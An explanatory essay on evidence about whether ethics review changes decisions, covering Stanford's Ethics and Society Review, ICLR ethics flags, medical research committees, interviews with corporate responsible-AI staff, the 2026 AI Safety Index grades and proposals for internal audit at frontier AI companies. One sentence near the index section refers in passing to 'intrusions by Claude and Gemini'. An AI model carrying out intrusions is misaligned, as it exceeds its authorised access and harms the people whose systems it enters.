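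## What studies show about whether ethics review changes decisions

A single case can show that an ethics board stopped something, but not how often boards do so. Researchers have studied this question mostly in universities and medicine. Evidence about companies comes mainly from staff interviews and ratings based on published policies.

### Stanford's review of AI grants

In 2020 Stanford University made ethics review a condition of some of its funding for AI research. American universities already had institutional review boards, which approve studies on people. But under US rules, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, and many decline to review AI projects without human subjects. Stanford intended the new Ethics and Society Review to cover harms to society.

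*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes how the university's AI institute reviewed funding proposals. Applicants added a statement of at least a page that described the project's risks to society, gave principles for reducing them, and explained how the design followed those principles. The institute first judged the proposals on scientific merit and sent the ones it wanted to fund to the ethics panel. At least two professors then read each proposal, one from roughly the same field and one from another, and rated their concern from 1 to 5. The panel discussed the most worrying projects and either recommended funding or asked the researchers for a response.

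The panel advised the institute, which made the final decision. But the institute didn't release the money until the review was complete, so researchers had a good reason to answer the panel's questions.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals, three of them more than once, but in the end it supported all 41. The review may still have had an effect, since its purpose was to improve projects. But these results don't show whether the panel would have recommended against a project whose researchers refused to change it. At least one panellist had wanted to veto several projects.

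One of the large projects aimed to build AI tutors for schools. The panel worried that a tutor trained to keep students engaged might focus on those it was most likely to retain and neglect those most likely to drop out, who are often poorer. The researchers agreed to test the tutor with diverse groups and consult experts on educational equity. The panel had also asked whether the tutor would replace teachers, so the researchers promised to design it for classrooms with a teacher present.

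Another team wanted to measure stress at work with sensors, which employers could use to monitor their staff. After two rounds of discussion, the team promised that every paper it published would explain the design's privacy protections and why they mattered. That might influence other researchers, but it wouldn't stop an employer from using a similar sensor without the protections.

### What the researchers said had changed

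Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects and got responses from 23 projects. Of those who responded, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, compared with 67% of those whose proposals the panel had sent back. The small difference suggests that writing the statement had some effect by itself. One engineer described spending two hours thinking of bad uses for the technology to avoid being embarrassed in front of the panel.

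The interviews suggest a more modest effect. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, from 15 projects, four could name a concrete change they had made. One of them was rethinking a project on well-being in buildings to make privacy its main question. Six others expected the review to influence their work later, and five thought it had changed nothing. The remaining researcher said the panel's comments on data collection came too late because the team had already collected the data.

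These answers are self-reported, and the study had no control group, so the researchers might have made some of the changes anyway. Nobody had measured their attitudes or plans before the review. A third of the seed projects didn't respond to the survey, and a few interviewees had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The people who ran the review also evaluated it, although they brought in outsiders to do the interviews.

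The written record is better evidence that the review gave most teams new information, whether or not they acted on it. In 26 of the 35 seed projects, panellists raised a risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned in their statement. Some interviewees complained that the panel listed concerns without saying how serious each one was.

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the US National Science Foundation. The most common risks were bias, in 80% of the institute's projects, and deliberate misuse, in 61%. One team realised while writing its statement that its algorithm for predicting chemical toxicity could also help someone design poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards than the team had proposed. The researchers consulted policymakers and other scientists, found the existing guidance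 inadequate, and voluntarily came back to the panel for help.

The letter doesn't report how many projects failed the review or changed because of it, so the 2021 evaluation remains the main evidence of the review's effects. The institute could get stronger evidence by randomly assigning low-risk projects to receive the panel's comments either before they start or later, then comparing the designs.

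### Ethics flags at an AI conference

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) compares documents instead of relying on self-reports. It examines submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main AI conferences, where reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. The study found 2,498 flagged submissions from 2022 to 2026, of which 1,857 were withdrawn or rejected. It traced 446 of them to later public versions and checked whether the authors had dealt with the concern.

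Of the flagged papers, 217 showed no visible change related to the flag. In another 153, the authors mainly changed how they discussed the issue, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations. In only 76 papers, or 17%, did the authors change the methods or procedures that the reviewer had objected to, for example by removing identifying details from their data or adding safety tests.

The true effect could be larger than 17%, because the study misses authors who abandoned a project after a flag and leaves out accepted papers, on which reviewers may have had more influence. It could also be smaller, because some of the 76 might have changed for unrelated reasons. Ethics reviewers do sometimes change a conference's decision. Nishi and colleagues note that in 2021 another large conference, NeurIPS, made several acceptances conditional and rejected one paper on ethical grounds.

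The team also read the full review history of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after a rejection, when those reviewers no longer had any say. An AI company could similarly drop its commitments after its ethics board approves a release on conditions, unless the board later checks whether the company kept them. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that conferences review a project's ethics before the authors collect their data.

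### Committees that approve medical research

Many countries have long required a research ethics committee to approve medical studies on people, and a fair amount of research has examined whether these committees agree with each other. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* cites several studies that found them inconsistent. *The Structure and Function of Research Ethics Committees in Africa* (Kass, Hyder and colleagues, 2007) also reports that many studies, in the United States and elsewhere, found different committees reaching different conclusions. One American study it cites reported "serious concerns" about the quality of 14% of reviews. Another found that committees focused on consent documents and spent less time on risk and on whether participants were really volunteering.

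Some disagreement among committees is reasonable, because a study can be riskier in one hospital than in another. But if the proposal and the circumstances are the same, approval shouldn't depend on which committee receives it. Checklists and standard procedures can make committees more consistent without necessarily making them better at protecting people, since every committee could check the same forms and miss the same danger.

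There is much less evidence on whether ethics review makes participants safer. Coleman and Bouësseau (2008), in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*, argue that countries spend a lot on these committees but give too little attention to whether they protect participants. Audits and accreditation programmes mostly assess a committee's structure and procedures. Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, collected 198 empirical studies of ethics review and reported that there was still no consensus on how to assess it.

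The effect of ethics review is hard to measure, partly because compulsory review leaves few similar unreviewed trials for comparison. Serious harm is also rare in most research, and a committee that prevents an injury usually can't prove that the injury would have happened. Researchers may also design safer studies because they expect a review, and counting rejections would miss that benefit.

Medical committees may still be useful. The United States adopted its system after abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, in which researchers left Black men untreated for decades, and a committee independent of the researchers would probably have objected. But the evidence doesn't show how much protection a typical committee provides today. The effect of China's new AI committees is also unclear, because a legal duty to review projects doesn't establish that the reviews prevent harm. The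 effect of a board at a frontier AI company would be even harder to measure, because such a board reviews a few models a year for risks of catastrophes that have not yet happened.

### What ethics staff at companies report

At companies, researchers usually have to rely on the accounts of employees willing to talk. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Colleagues were generally friendly towards their work, but the ethics staff lacked the authority to require changes. They described three main obstacles:

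- Product launches came first. Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when a serious change would delay the release.
- Companies rewarded what they could measure. One former intern had to look for proof that limiting harmful activity on a platform would cost less money than allowing it, and he never saw evidence that strong.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

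Engineers asked ethics staff what threshold they had to meet, for example whether a fairness score of 80% or 85% was enough, and the staff often had no clear answer.

Because the staff had little formal power, raising a problem was a personal risk. One man started the AI ethics work at his company, then left because he expected to become a whistleblower and saw no protections. Others said people from marginalised groups were especially exposed to this risk.

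A few interviewees described a more formal process, which they mostly liked. Product teams completed an impact assessment early, and a committee had to approve "sensitive" uses. This fits the evidence from Stanford that reviewers have more influence when they are involved early and have something to withhold. However, a handful of favourable opinions can't show that the committees stopped harmful products.

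The sample is small and may not be typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. People with a grievance may also have been more willing to talk, or more afraid to. The team separately asked ten product managers at large technology companies about their employers' ethics work. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

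Metcalf, Moss and boyd reached a related conclusion in their 2019 article *Owning Ethics*. As Ali and colleagues summarise it, ethics staff have to work against three common beliefs in the industry: that technology can solve social problems, that the most talented people rise to the top, and that the market should decide. A company with these beliefs might treat an ethical problem as a bug for its best engineers to fix, without considering whether to build the product at all.

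### The charge of ethics washing

Critics call some corporate ethics work "ethics washing", meaning that a company sets up principles, teams or boards mainly to protect its reputation. The interviews partly support this charge, since a company that creates an ethics team but gives it no authority gets most of the publicity and gives up little. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. Companies' own statistics don't establish whether ethics review changes decisions, because Microsoft counts its reviews without giving their outcomes and Meta's implementation figures include work it says it was already doing.

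Ali and colleagues think it is too simple to charge companies with hiring ethics staff for appearances, because the people hired may still take the job seriously. The staff they interviewed found allies, learned who had influence in each product team, and presented ethical problems as problems of product quality. One woman said she hardly ever used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. Staff sometimes got changes made this way without formal power to demand them.

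This approach works best when the ethical choice also improves the product. It is much less useful when the two conflict, as they did for the intern who had to prove that a safer platform would be more profitable. It also depends on individuals, so a change may disappear when the person who argued for it leaves.

The two views are compatible, because a company's motives don't fully determine what its board can do. A company that sets up a board for its reputation gives the members some leverage, since their resignation would look worse than never having appointed them. The resignations at Axon are an example. Motives are hard to establish, so it is probably more useful to ask whether a review has ever led the company to give up something it wanted, such as the face recognition sales Microsoft says it refused.

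### Rating companies on their governance

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, regularly has outside experts grade AI companies. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. Four of the indicators concerned governance and accountability. The Future of Life Institute gave these grades:

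| Company | Governance and accountability | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| Z.ai | F | D- |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The index advises OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. This would make the group's recommendations binding, though leadership would still appoint its members. The index says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executives. It also finds that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

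Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers based these grades largely on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures. The institute also sent the companies a survey, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it. The grades could therefore underrate companies that keep good internal procedures private and overrate those that don't follow their published policies. The reviewers do consider conduct when it is public. For example, they judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

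The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades, so a small difference, such as between a C and a C-, probably means little. The index also covers evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before the public knew about the attack on Hugging Face or the intrusions by Claude and Gemini. Anthropic's B suggests that its governance is better designed than its competitors', but it doesn't measure how often that governance has changed a decision.

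### The case for internal audit

Company directors have repeatedly had to depend on executives for information about the executives' own decisions, and outside ratings can't fix this problem. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a team of auditors who would be independent of senior management and report directly to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee.

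Schuett draws on the "three lines" model that many large companies use. In the first line, the teams that develop and release products manage the risks of their own work. In the second, risk and compliance specialists help and challenge those teams. In the third, internal auditors check on the directors' behalf whether the first two lines are doing their jobs. Internal auditors could find risk management practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the current level of risk, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

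Such a team might well have helped OpenAI's directors, who learned of the unapproved GPT-4 test in India only by chance. But an auditor working only for OpenAI might still have missed a test that Microsoft ran by itself.

Internal audit would not replace an ethics board. An audit of Axon could have established that its chief executive had failed to consult the ethics board about putting armed drones in schools, but it would not normally decide whether they belonged there.

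Schuett acknowledges that audits slow down work, that senior managers can gain control of the auditors, and that the auditors may not be skilled enough to recognise a bad practice. Management control is especially serious because it would bring back the original problem. If the chief executive sets the auditors' budget or decides on their promotions, the directors could again get management's version of events, this time with an auditor's approval.

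A later paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), considers practical choices such as how much technical information auditors should see and whether to hire them from outside. Outsiders may be more independent, but giving them access to a company's most sensitive models creates a security risk. The company also has to decide how often to audit. At a company like Anthropic, which now finishes training a model about once a month, an auditor who came once a year might not find a skipped test until long after the model had helped build its successors.

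The argument for internal audit is based largely on practice in other high-risk industries and still needs testing at AI companies. Better information would help directors only if they could act on it. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023 but couldn't prevent his return.
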